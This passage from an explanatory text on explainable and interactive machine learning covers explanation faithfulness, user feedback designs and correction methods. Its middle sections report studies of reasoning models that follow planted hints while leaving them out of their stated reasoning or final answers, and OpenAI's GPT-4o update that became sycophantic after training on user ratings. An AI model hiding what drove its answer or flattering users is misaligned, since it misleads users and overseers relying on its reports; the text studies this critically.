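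The pension calculator in the study was always right, so the experiment tested whether explanations teach people a task, not whether they help people find a system's errors. The problem with ratings is probably worse for faulty systems, because a smooth explanation can hide the fault. People's ratings of their own understanding are no more reliable than their satisfaction ratings. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding lower after taking a test of it.

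### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

Even a sound explanation can mislead people who use it to answer a question it doesn't cover. In the 2013 music study, every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although they could see a full list of its inputs.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this problem with a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning, who looked at three explanations of one applicant's score. A feature-importance chart showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the score. A counterfactual explanation listed the smallest set of changes that would improve the score. A set of curves showed how the score would change if one feature varied and the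 rest stayed the same.

The participants generally understood what each explanation showed directly. When the researchers asked about something it did not show, they seldom replied that they couldn't tell:

- Four people thought the feature-importance chart showed which way to change a feature. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be too low. But a count of missed payments, for instance, lowers a score by being too high.
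- Seven people took the features in the smallest set of changes to be the ones that had mattered most to the original score.
- All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve, and all nine assumed that one applicant's curves would hold for other applicants.

In an interactive system, such mistakes can lead users to make bad corrections. A user who misreads the chart in the first way would tell the system to move a feature in the wrong direction.

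Showing participants all three explanations side by side did not reliably help, because they tended to settle on a favourite and treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation did not help much either, because participants still believed that the original explanation had also answered their question. Xuan and colleagues therefore built another chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. If the explanation on the screen can't answer a user's question, the chatbot first states why and then shows one that can.

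In an online test, 316 people saw either the feature-importance chart or the curves. Some had only a brief note on what the explanation showed, some had a chatbot that stated its limits, and some had the full Navigator. Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Unanswerable questions recognised | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and another explanation shown |
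|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-importance chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped, and adding a suitable explanation helped further. All these differences were statistically reliable. Participants also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer (80.4% correct with the Navigator and the chart, against 67.6% with the chart alone), so they had not simply become more cautious. Some of the improvement may come from practice, though, because the chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants and spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of 10. No online group saw the other explanation without a statement of limits, so the evidence that this explanation alone is not enough comes only from the nine interviews. Even people who had used the Navigator missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

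The ratings would again have misled a designer. People whose chatbot stated the limits of the feature-importance chart understood the chart better than people who had only the brief note, but they rated it as less detailed, even though both groups saw the same chart.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

Designers can compute an explanation of a decision tree or a naive Bayes classifier from the model itself. A large language model usually explains an answer by generating more text, which is not guaranteed to describe how the model produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes that process, which is close to what Kulesza and colleagues call soundness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the decision process directly. All measures of faithfulness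 are therefore indirect, and their results can vary with the task and the model.

One common way to test explanations is to introduce a cause for a model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with various hints that pointed to a wrong answer. For example, a model might be told that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, or that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. For the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, Young used another language model to judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

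The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not clearly better. The rate varied widely with the type of hint. It was 79.4% for a hint about illicit access to the answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second automatic procedure gave an overall figure of 82.6% for the same cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study but 39% in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that Young was extending (Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% there). Young attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Each model also answered each version of a question only once, so some switches may have been due to chance, and in those cases leaving the hint out of the reasoning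 was correct.

Where the acknowledgement appears matters more to users. A cruder keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and avoid mentioning it, but final answers may leave it out simply because they are short. Users who see only the final answer will usually not find out about the hint, so a product that hides the working removes most of their chance to notice, for example, that a model agreed with them only because they had stated an opinion.

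Tools that examine a model's internal workings do not yet solve the problem of choosing an explanation that helps users find errors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of language models' behaviour by changing something and observing the result. On a small model, Qwen3-8B, no prediction method that used these tools did better than one that only read the transcript.

### Displays that help people check the reasoning

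In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the layout of a model's working makes it easier for readers to find mistakes. In the study, 125 American undergraduates each checked ten worked solutions to school maths problems and named the faulty step if they thought there was one. One group read plain text. The other groups had interactive displays with coloured variables, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps. These displays presented the solution as short blocks of text, simple program code or a diagram of connected boxes.

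| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Named the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats were reliably better than plain text, both for judging solutions and for finding the faulty step. They did not differ reliably from each other in judging solutions, and none of the differences in time between two formats was reliable. (Zhou and colleagues print an identical overall test result for accuracy, step-finding and time, which is presumably a copying error, but the comparisons between formats have their own figures.)

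Nine of the ten solutions that each student saw contained an error. A student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group, so the scores for judging solutions partly reflect how willing students were to say "wrong". Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about how often students reject correct ones. The scores for naming the faulty step are better evidence, because students couldn't get those right by rejecting everything. The interactive displays also differed from plain text in several ways, so the improvement may come from the colours or the summary rather than the interaction.

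A better display does not make the reasoning more faithful. The study used solutions with known errors, such as a wrong unit or a missing step, that a careful reader can find on the page. If a planted hint had determined the answer and the text did not mention the hint, a diagram of that text would omit it too.

### A check that a designer can run

Without looking inside the program, a designer can test an explanation by changing only the feature it names and checking whether the output changes. Suppose the program labels the coach's email "hockey" and highlights "goal", "pitch" and "team" as its reasons. The designer replaces each word in turn with a rough synonym that is not in the classifier's vocabulary, so the classifier ignores it.

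| Change to the email | Probability of hockey | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | hockey |
| "goal" becomes "aim" | 18% | baseball |
| "pitch" becomes "throw" | 87% | hockey |
| "team" becomes "squad" | 45% | baseball |

The word "goal" passes because it drove the label. Replacing it with "aim" changes the label but not the sentence's meaning, which also exposes the classifier's mistake. The word "pitch" fails because removing this supposed reason for hockey makes hockey more likely. The highlighting method that Smith-Renner and colleagues used has this fault. Replacing "team" also changes the label, but only because the decision was so close, so the designer should record how far the probability moves as well as whether the label changes.

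The designer should also test whether the explanation is complete by changing words it does not name. If the program had highlighted only "goal", replacing "pitch" would show that the explanation had left out an equally strong influence. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses an automated version of this test, which inserts an adjective or adverb at a random place. If the model's prediction changes and its new explanation does not mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

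A language model can give different outputs for the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes, so one comparison proves little. Suppose one labels the coach's email as hockey and gives "goal" as its reason. If it chooses hockey in 14 of 20 runs with "goal" and in 13 of 20 with "aim" in its place, there is no sign that the word mattered. If it chooses hockey in only 3 of 20 runs with "aim", the word almost certainly mattered.

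An edit can also change more than the designer intended. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) deals with this by having a language model change one concept in a question, keep the others the same and check that the result is still coherent. The explanation the model gives after the edit is also worth checking. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), which applies the method to questions about images, passes a model only if both its answer and its explanation reflect the change. A model that still cited the word "goal" after the designer had removed it would fail.

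Designers with thousands of outputs will want to automate the scoring, but someone has to check the scores. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed practitioners for *ExCritique*, a tool for reviewing explanations in bulk. The practitioners found automatic quality scores hard to interpret and wanted people to verify them.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that a model could pass every test of this kind, however carefully done, even if the process that generated its explanations never used the real cause. This hardly matters for the coach's email, where the explanation pointed to the right word, but a process that was right by coincidence may give wrong explanations for emails the designer did not test.

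## Choosing what users can tell the system

Suppose the coach's assistant has found out that the email program filed the coach's message under hockey because it counted "goal" as a hockey word, although the coach meant an aim. The kinds of feedback the designer has built in determine whether the assistant can tell the program about the mistake. The table shows what the assistant could enter for five common kinds.

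| Kind of feedback | What the assistant could enter | What it leaves open | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rating | Thumbs-down | What was wrong and what would be right | One click |
| Corrected label | "Baseball" | Which words should have counted | One click per email, for many emails |
| Feature-level feedback | "Pitch" counts towards baseball | What the word means in other sentences | Knowing which words matter |
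| Written rule | File emails with "pitch" and "team" under baseball | Every email the rule does not cover | Thinking of variants and exceptions |
| Plain-language instruction | "Goal" can also mean an aim, so check the sentence | How the model will interpret this | Finding the right wording and checking its effect |

Only the plain-language instruction records what the assistant knows. It also requires a model that can interpret sentences, such as a large language model, and a naive Bayes classifier cannot use it. The choice of what users can say therefore partly determines which model the designer can use.

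### What approval ratings reward

When a program sorts items into two folders, a thumbs-down is equivalent to correcting the label, because only one other answer is possible. A chatbot's answer can be wrong in many ways, so a thumbs-down doesn't identify the error, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user found the answer correct, clear or merely flattering.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which such ratings probably did harm. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

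OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings were probably one of several causes.

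The tests before the launch had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users and measured their responses partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users seemed to like it, but if people tend to reward agreeable answers, a test based on their ratings will favour a model that has learned to give them. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and said it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

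The number of ChatGPT users made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality could not suit them all. A user who gives a comforting answer a thumbs-up is judging one conversation, but the rating can affect how the model answers everyone.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots already in public use, reports similar problems. The developers trained a model to predict which responses would get a thumbs-up, but found it unsuitable as a direct target for training. Users often left clarifying questions unrated and rated the final answer instead, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries like "have a good night" are common, so the predictor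 favoured flattery. The developers kept it only as an additional score for ranking candidate responses.

A clearer signal solves only part of this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses a heart emoji, partly because it is unambiguous and correlates with long-term satisfaction, but the emoji doesn't show why the user was satisfied. Users' next messages often contain more detail, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes such feedback as noisy training data. Ratings are more useful for finding answers that someone should look into, since, as OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

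### Labels for cases the system chooses

A corrected label gives the system the right answer if the user knows it. Few users want to label hundreds of examples, so designers often use active learning, in which the user typically labels the cases where the system's predictions are least certain. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of also showing users the system's own answer and the reasons for it.

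The study analysed the work of 36 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who judged from census details, such as age, occupation and education, whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group of 12 only gave labels. Another saw the model's prediction and confirmed or rejected it. The third also saw a bar chart of the five features that had influenced the prediction most.

Everyone practised on 20 cases and saw the true answer after each. They then labelled 20 cases for a new model that had learned from only two examples, and 20 for a mature model that had learned from about 200 more. Half the participants worked with the mature model first. Unlike the sports-email experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues, this experiment retrained the model after every answer.

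| | Labels only | Prediction shown | Prediction and explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model: correct labels | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| New model: labels that matched its prediction | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| New model: change in accuracy | +13.7 points | +11.7 points | +11.8 points |
| Mature model: correct labels | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Mature model: labels that matched its prediction | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
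| Mature model: change in accuracy | +0.1 points | +0.2 points | −0.2 points |

Showing people the model's predictions or explanations did not reliably change how much the models improved. People's labels matched the predictions more often when they could see the predictions, and more often still when they also saw an explanation. Those who only gave labels could not see the predictions, so their match rate is a baseline free of that influence. Ghai and colleagues suspect the increase came from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen.

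In groups of 12, these averages could easily differ by chance. The statistical tests support a narrower finding about how well people knew the task, as measured by the practice cases. Compared with predictions alone, explanations made people who knew the task well label more accurately and people who knew it poorly label less accurately (p = .03 for the interaction). This second group also accepted more wrong predictions when they saw explanations (p = .05), although the researchers had expected explanations to help them most.

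When a user confirms a wrong prediction because the explanation looks plausible, the error enters the training data as a correct example. This risk was probably small in the sports-email experiments, where nearly everyone knew the answers. It is greater when users give feedback on subjects they only half know, and the explanation won't help them catch the error if they don't know enough to see what is wrong with it.

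Active learning adds to the difficulty because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. One of the researchers, who knew the data very well, matched the census answer only 75% of the time. With the mature model, participants' labels were little more accurate than chance, and adding 20 of these labels barely changed the model's accuracy. Ghai and colleagues suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them the model's, or showing only part of the explanation, but they tested neither idea.

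The explanations were better at drawing out what else people wanted to say. Participants who saw them could comment on each one, and 142 of their 258 comments contained usable feedback. In 81 of these, participants wanted a feature to count more or less. In another 28, they wanted the system to add or drop a feature or reverse its effect, and ten were about combinations of features, such as working hours mattering less in farming and fishing. Most comments dealt with a single feature. People who saw predictions without explanations wrote mainly about the person's job, which was not always the feature that most influenced the model's prediction.

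None of these comments could change the model, which learned only from labels. With the new model, people who saw explanations also reported a higher mental workload, averaging 3.0 out of 5 compared with 2.1 for people who only gave labels. The increase was statistically significant only among people with some knowledge of AI.

### Adjusting the weight of individual words

EluciDebug, which Kulesza and colleagues had built several years earlier, accepts the most common of these requests, a change in how much one feature counts. It shows each word the classifier uses as a pair of bars, one for hockey and one for baseball. Users can drag a bar up or down, and they can add or remove words. The bars change the classifier's estimate of how probable a word is in each class:

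P(word | class) = (F + p) / (sum of F for all words + sum of p for all words)

F is how often the word occurs in the training emails for that class, and p is the number of imagined occurrences added to F. Normally p is 1 for every word, which gives the ordinary naive Bayes formula. Dragging a word's bar up increases its p.

Suppose a word accounts for 5 of the 500 word occurrences in baseball mail, including the usual imagined ones. Its probability is 5/500, or .010. If the user's adjustment adds five imagined occurrences, the probability becomes 10/505, or about .020. Every other word becomes about 1% less probable in baseball mail because the total has risen from 500 to 505.

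The effect of a fixed adjustment would shrink as the user labelled more emails. Once the word had occurred 50 times among 5,000, five extra occurrences would raise its probability only from .010 to .011. EluciDebug therefore adds more imagined occurrences as the real ones increase. Here it would add 50, making the probability 100/5,050, again about .020.

Doubling the baseball probability of "pitch" in this way would give the coach's email a probability of about 64% for baseball, but it would not help the program distinguish the two meanings of "goal".

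#### The experiment

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. They had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible at sorting emails into hockey and baseball. The program started with ten labelled emails, and they could label up to 1,185 more. Thirty-seven people used a version that gave no explanations and accepted only labels. The other 40 used the full version, with explanations, bars and labels.

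The researchers measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For a filter that looks for hockey emails, precision is the share of emails it labels as hockey that are about hockey, and recall is the share of all hockey emails that it finds. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Average per person | Labels only | Full EluciDebug |
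|---|---|---|
| Emails labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | None | 61 |
| Mental-model score (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| F1 with a limited word list | .77 | .85 |
| Gain in F1 per action, limited word list | .16% | .34% |
| F1 with all words | .94 | .87 |

People with the full version produced a better classifier with about a quarter as many labels, and each of their actions improved it about twice as much. But these results apply to a classifier that used only a few words. For people who could only label, the program used the ten most informative words and chose them again after each label. People with the full version had to edit the list themselves and ended with about 36 words on average. The score of .85 therefore came from a longer, hand-picked list, and the score of .77 from a short automatic one.

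When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the scores using every word in the labelled emails, the result reversed, and plain labelling scored higher, .94 to .87. But the recalculation ignored people's changes to individual words, so it compared only the effect of 182 labels with that of 47. It therefore does not show that labels are better than feature-level feedback when the classifier uses all words. A classifier that combined the full vocabulary with the users' adjustments might have done better than either, but nobody tested one.

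The gain per action is also an imperfect measure of effort. People who could only label took about ten seconds per action, performing about 182 in 30 minutes, while the others took about 17 seconds and performed about 108. Later actions tend to bring smaller improvements, which lowers the average for whoever does more. But when Kulesza and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, plain labelling was never ahead.

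Feature-level feedback is therefore most useful when there are few examples or the user needs results quickly, as Alice does before the hockey season ends. Where examples are plentiful and easy to label, a designer should encourage labelling as well. The bars seem to have distracted people from labelling. Three people with the full version labelled nothing, whereas everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 emails.

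#### Understanding and results

To test people's mental models, the researchers showed them three short messages about swimming and tennis and asked how a program trained on these would sort 12 others, and why. Only the reasons counted towards the score. Most of the full version's advantage came from words with no obvious connection to either sport, on which its users scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8. But only its users had a sheet showing the important words during the test, so some of the difference may come from reading it. Few people in either group realised that the number of emails in each folder also affects the prediction.

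Across all 77 people, understanding correlated weakly with the accuracy of the final classifier (rho = .28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Even this may overstate the connection, because people with the full version did better on both measures, which could produce a correlation even if understanding made no difference within either group.

### Labels, rules and prompts compared

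Language models let people describe what they want in a prompt, a written instruction to the model. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, compared prompts with labels and rules. Each of the 37 participants, none of whom could program, built three filters to remove unwanted comments from YouTube videos about gun control, with 15 minutes for each filter. The researchers tested the filters on 100 comments that the participant had marked beforehand as ones to keep or remove.

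Filters based on prompts caught more of the unwanted comments than those based on labels or rules. Their recall was .21 higher than with labels and .23 higher than with rules, and their F1 was .14 and .11 higher, respectively. Precision was .10 higher for rules than for labels, and prompts did not differ reliably from either. Accuracy was about the same for all three.

Each type of feedback in the study came with its own kind of model, so the study did not compare the feedback types in isolation. Labels trained a naive Bayes classifier, whereas prompts went to GPT-4, which had already learned broadly what counts as abuse before the participant wrote anything. One participant said that a rule against offensive language might need 1,000 words, while ten would be enough for the language model. Users benefit from this, but the benefit comes from the model's earlier training as well as from what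 they tell it.

Prompt filters also gained their advantage early, reaching 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average and then levelling off. People found it hard to make any of the filters more precise, even when they could see what had gone wrong. The rule system showed which phrase had caused it to remove a comment. This helped if the user had forgotten a spelling or a synonym, but not if the same word was abusive in one comment and harmless in another, because a list of keywords cannot express that difference.

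People who wrote prompts could see which prompt had removed a comment, but not why the model had applied it to that comment. One person's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another person pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the filter still let that comment through. A third could not get the model to distinguish threats from other uses of "shoot" and "kill". The study used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and these failures are probably rarer with current models. But even a better model has to infer where a particular user draws the line between a mild insult and a harmful one.

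Participants had no clear favourite among labelling comments, writing rules and writing prompts. They found labelling the least demanding and least frustrating, but they looked at an average of 133 comments when using it, compared with 127 for rules and 53 for prompts. The number of comments people have to look at matters when many are abusive. Labelling suited people who recognised an unwanted comment when they saw it but could not define the type. Prompts suited those with clear, general preferences. Rules worked best for avoiding a specific topic, such as a bombing that someone did not want to read about.

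Some people distrusted labels because they could not tell what the system would learn from them. One person wondered what would happen if all the comments they labelled happened to mention Texas. Alice has the same difficulty with Bob's hockey messages. Rules avoid this uncertainty. Wang and colleagues point out that rules also make it easier for community moderators to answer for removals. A moderator can show a member the rule that removed a comment, whereas a prompt does not show how the model applied it.

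People also combined the methods. Some wrote prompts that were essentially lists of banned words, and others filled their prompts with examples, which is a kind of labelling. *DALL* (2026) supports such combinations by letting people label data with written rules, active learning and suggestions from a language model. Several users said the suggestions helped with cases they could not write rules for, though a few found the logic of the rules hard to understand at first.

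### Asking users for reasons

Another way to combine these methods is to ask users why an output was wrong and have a language model rewrite the prompt. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), users' reasons for considering an output a failure lead to both prompt changes and better test cases. Developers can still check later versions against these test cases after the original error is gone.

*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) tested whether this kind of involvement makes filters more accurate. Sixteen social-media users labelled YouTube comments, and a language model turned their labels into a first filter. The researchers then compared two ways of improving each filter. An automatic method rewrote the prompt using only the labels. In the interactive version, users could pick a mistake and explain it in their own words, choose from a list of common types of mistake, or edit the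 filter's description. They could then select one of several suggested revisions.

All 16 participants preferred the interactive version, and on average they thought it improved their filters more. On 100 comments that each person had labelled, its F1 was .756, compared with .749 for the automatic method, which is not a reliable difference. The researchers suggest that users may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, which a small test could miss. They also acknowledge that people may have overrated the result because they had worked on it.

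The test may have been slightly unfair to the interactive version, because people had labelled the test comments before they started correcting the filter. Some changed their minds while correcting it, and one realised that it should never have caught certain comments. The automatic method kept learning from people's original labels, and the test also used original labels as the correct answers.

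*Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu et al., 2025) presents a system for people who are still working out what they want. Someone who wants a filter for pictures of healthy food, for example, may not have thought about salads with creamy dressing. The system finds such borderline pictures and asks the user to label them. When the user disagrees with its answer, it also asks for a short reason. The user might say that a light drizzle of cream is acceptable but this salad has too much. A language model then drafts several new definitions of healthy food, and the system keeps the one that best fits all the user's labels so far.

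Nine people tried this system on one topic and a manual method on another, with about 45 minutes for each. In the manual method, they searched for borderline pictures and rewrote the definition themselves. The other topic was "paid to play", meaning pictures that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. The table compares the F1 of the finished classifiers with that of a model given only a short initial description.

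| Topic and method | Initial description | After the session |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, *Agile Deliberation* | .48 | .59 |
| Paid to play, manual | .43 | .51 |
| Healthy food, *Agile Deliberation* | .48 | .58 |
| Healthy food, manual | .82 | .79 |

The system improved the classifiers for both topics, and its users reported less effort than with the manual method. The comparison between the methods is weak because each row covers only four or five people. The people who worked manually on healthy food seem to have had a more conventional idea of it, since the initial description already matched their labels well and left little to improve. Scores just under .6 also mean that the classifiers still disagreed with the user's own judgment on many pictures.

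The people who wrote definitions manually had trouble thinking of pictures that would test those definitions. One said it was hard to search for exceptions without knowing where the borderline was. Others worried that editing a definition to fix one picture would make the filter worse on the rest. Showing people borderline cases helps with the first problem, and checking each new definition against all the labels they have already given helps with the second.

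Users cannot fix some errors, however well they explain them. In a three-week trial, ten YouTube creators used the *Promptimizer* method to build 41 filters for the comments on their own channels. They were generally satisfied, but filters that depended on anything outside the text of a comment worked poorly. One creator tried to remove comments that had nothing to do with the video, but the filter had no information about the video. Another creator's filter for personal attacks also caught insults between two viewers who were arguing with each other. She knew what the mistake was, but rewording the filter could hardly have fixed it, because the filter did not use the rest of the thread. The developers would have had to add that information.

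## Making the model follow a correction

When the coach's assistant tells the naive Bayes classifier that "pitch" indicates baseball, the 20% rule lowers the probability of hockey from about 53% to 43%, and the label changes. The assistant can also work out how the correction will affect other emails. The odds of baseball rise by a factor of 1.2 / 0.8, or 1.5, in every email that contains "pitch" once, so the label switches only in those where the classifier had put the probability of hockey between 50% and 60%. Predictions for emails without the word do not change.

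The assistant can do this because the classifier stores what it has learned about "pitch" as a separate pair of numbers. A neural network doesn't store what it learns about each input separately. It passes its inputs through layers of units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer before and sends on the result. Even the small network that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez trained to read handwritten digits for *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and about 41,000 weights. Each pixel feeds 50 units, and the effect of those units on the output depends on later weights that all the pixels share. A person can therefore know that the network relies on the wrong pixel and still not know which weights to change.

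Designers usually avoid this problem by turning the user's correction into new training examples or a new training goal, then letting the training procedure set the weights.

### Turning a correction into training examples

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, use the first approach. Their method, CAIPI, adds explanations to active learning and repeats four steps:

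1. The model trains on the labelled examples and picks an unlabelled one.
2. It predicts a label, and a separate program called LIME explains the prediction. LIME removes random parts of the input, such as words, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple formula to the results.
3. The user checks the label and the explanation.
4. CAIPI turns any correction into training examples, and the model trains again.

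If the label is wrong, the user supplies the right one, as in ordinary active learning. If the label is right but the explanation cites something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant parts. Ordinary active learning can't handle the second case because the prediction would count as a success.

Suppose the email program correctly files a message under hockey, but mainly because the message contains the word "Friday". The local team plays on Fridays, so the word was common in the hockey emails the program learned from. The assistant marks "Friday" as irrelevant. CAIPI then makes several copies of the message, replaces "Friday" with a different word in each, such as "Tuesday" or "tomorrow", and labels them all "hockey". With three copies per marked word, marking two words would add six examples.

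A linear classifier shows why this works. Its score for an email is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ and x₂ are two features of the email, w₁ and w₂ are their weights and b is a constant. Two copies of an email that differ only in x₂ get the same score only if w₂ is zero. Since the copies have the same label, training tends to push w₂ towards zero. It may not reach exactly zero, because the classifier can put both copies on the same side of the dividing line without giving them equal scores.

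#### The test with a planted shortcut

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They added a grey patch to a corner of every picture. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch depended on the category, so a network could classify them well from the patch alone. In the test pictures, the shade was random.

| Correction | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures |
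|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One copy of each picture with a random patch | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Three copies | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Five copies | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Penalty on using the patch (the method of Ross and colleagues) | 89.8% | 85.3% |

Without corrections, the network misclassified more than half of the test pictures. Adding one corrected copy of each training picture removed most of these errors, and adding more copies helped little. Accuracy on the training pictures fell because the network could no longer rely on the patch. A developer who looked only at training accuracy would have concluded that the corrections made the network worse.

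The researchers generated these corrections automatically by varying the patch in copies of every training picture, as if a user had marked the patch in each one. In their other experiments, a simulated user corrected one example at a time, but it always gave the right label and marked every irrelevant part that appeared in the explanation. The only people in the study were 17 students, who looked at recorded learning sessions and made no corrections. The results therefore show that a model can follow good corrections, but not whether users would supply them.

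Some models hardly respond even to perfect corrections. Teso and Kersting ran an experiment with small coloured images that fitted two rules at once. The four corners had the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Labels could not show which rule was meant, so the simulated user corrected the explanations in favour of one of them. A linear classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features barely changed, while a version that sets most of its weights to zero moved clearly towards the chosen rule. They conclude that feedback works "so long as the chosen model can capture it clearly".

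In the longer version of their paper, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), Teso and Kersting point out that a model's early explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw the user's attention to the wrong things. They suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds, but this also delays the corrections that would help a poor model most.

CAIPI would not help the coach's assistant much. When the program mislabels an email, as it did the coach's, CAIPI has the user supply only the correct label. It does not use the assistant's discovery that "goal" caused the error. A designer could extend the method by making copies of the email with the corrected label and different words in place of "goal". Training on these copies would teach the model to label such an email as baseball with or without the word.

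CAIPI also assumes that the user can understand the parts of the input. *LIMEADE* (2020) is a related method for models whose inputs the user can't interpret. The user responds in the same everyday terms as the explanation, and the method generates artificial examples using the model's input features and retrains the model on them.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues leave the training examples as they are and change the goal. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Normally the loss measures how wrong the network's answers are. Ross and colleagues add a charge for depending on inputs that the user has marked as irrelevant:

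L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log(ŷₙₖ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log(ŷₙₖ))² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The loss |
| Σ | Add up over all values of the letter below |
| n, k, d | The training example, the class and the input (such as a pixel) |
| yₙₖ | 1 if example n belongs to class k, otherwise 0 |
| ŷₙₖ | The probability the network gives to class k for example n |
| Aₙ_d | 1 if the user marked input d as irrelevant in example n, otherwise 0 |
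| xₙ_d | The value of input d in example n |
| ∂/∂xₙ_d | How fast the quantity after it changes when that input changes slightly (the gradient) |
| θᵢ | One of the network's weights |
| λ₁, λ₂ | How heavily the second and third parts count |

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the third is a common penalty that keeps the weights small. The second part is new, and it is zero for any input the user has not marked. At a marked input, it grows with the square of the gradient, so the network can reduce it only by becoming less sensitive to that input.

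In most of their experiments, Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000. A marked pixel with a gradient of .01 then adds 1,000 × .01², or .1, to the loss. The first part of the loss adds about the same amount for a picture when the network gives the right digit a probability of 90%. A gradient of .1 would add 10, so ignoring the pixel would lower the total loss, even if the network became much less certain of its answers.

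Designers normally choose such a setting by trying several and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on validation examples. This fails if those examples contain the same shortcut, because the best-scoring network will be one that still uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about equal. In their test, a setting ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a much higher one made the network no more accurate than guessing.

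They chose a penalty over a ban because people's marks may be imprecise. They also decided against rewarding the network for using the inputs people consider relevant, since nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

#### Results and a gap in the formula

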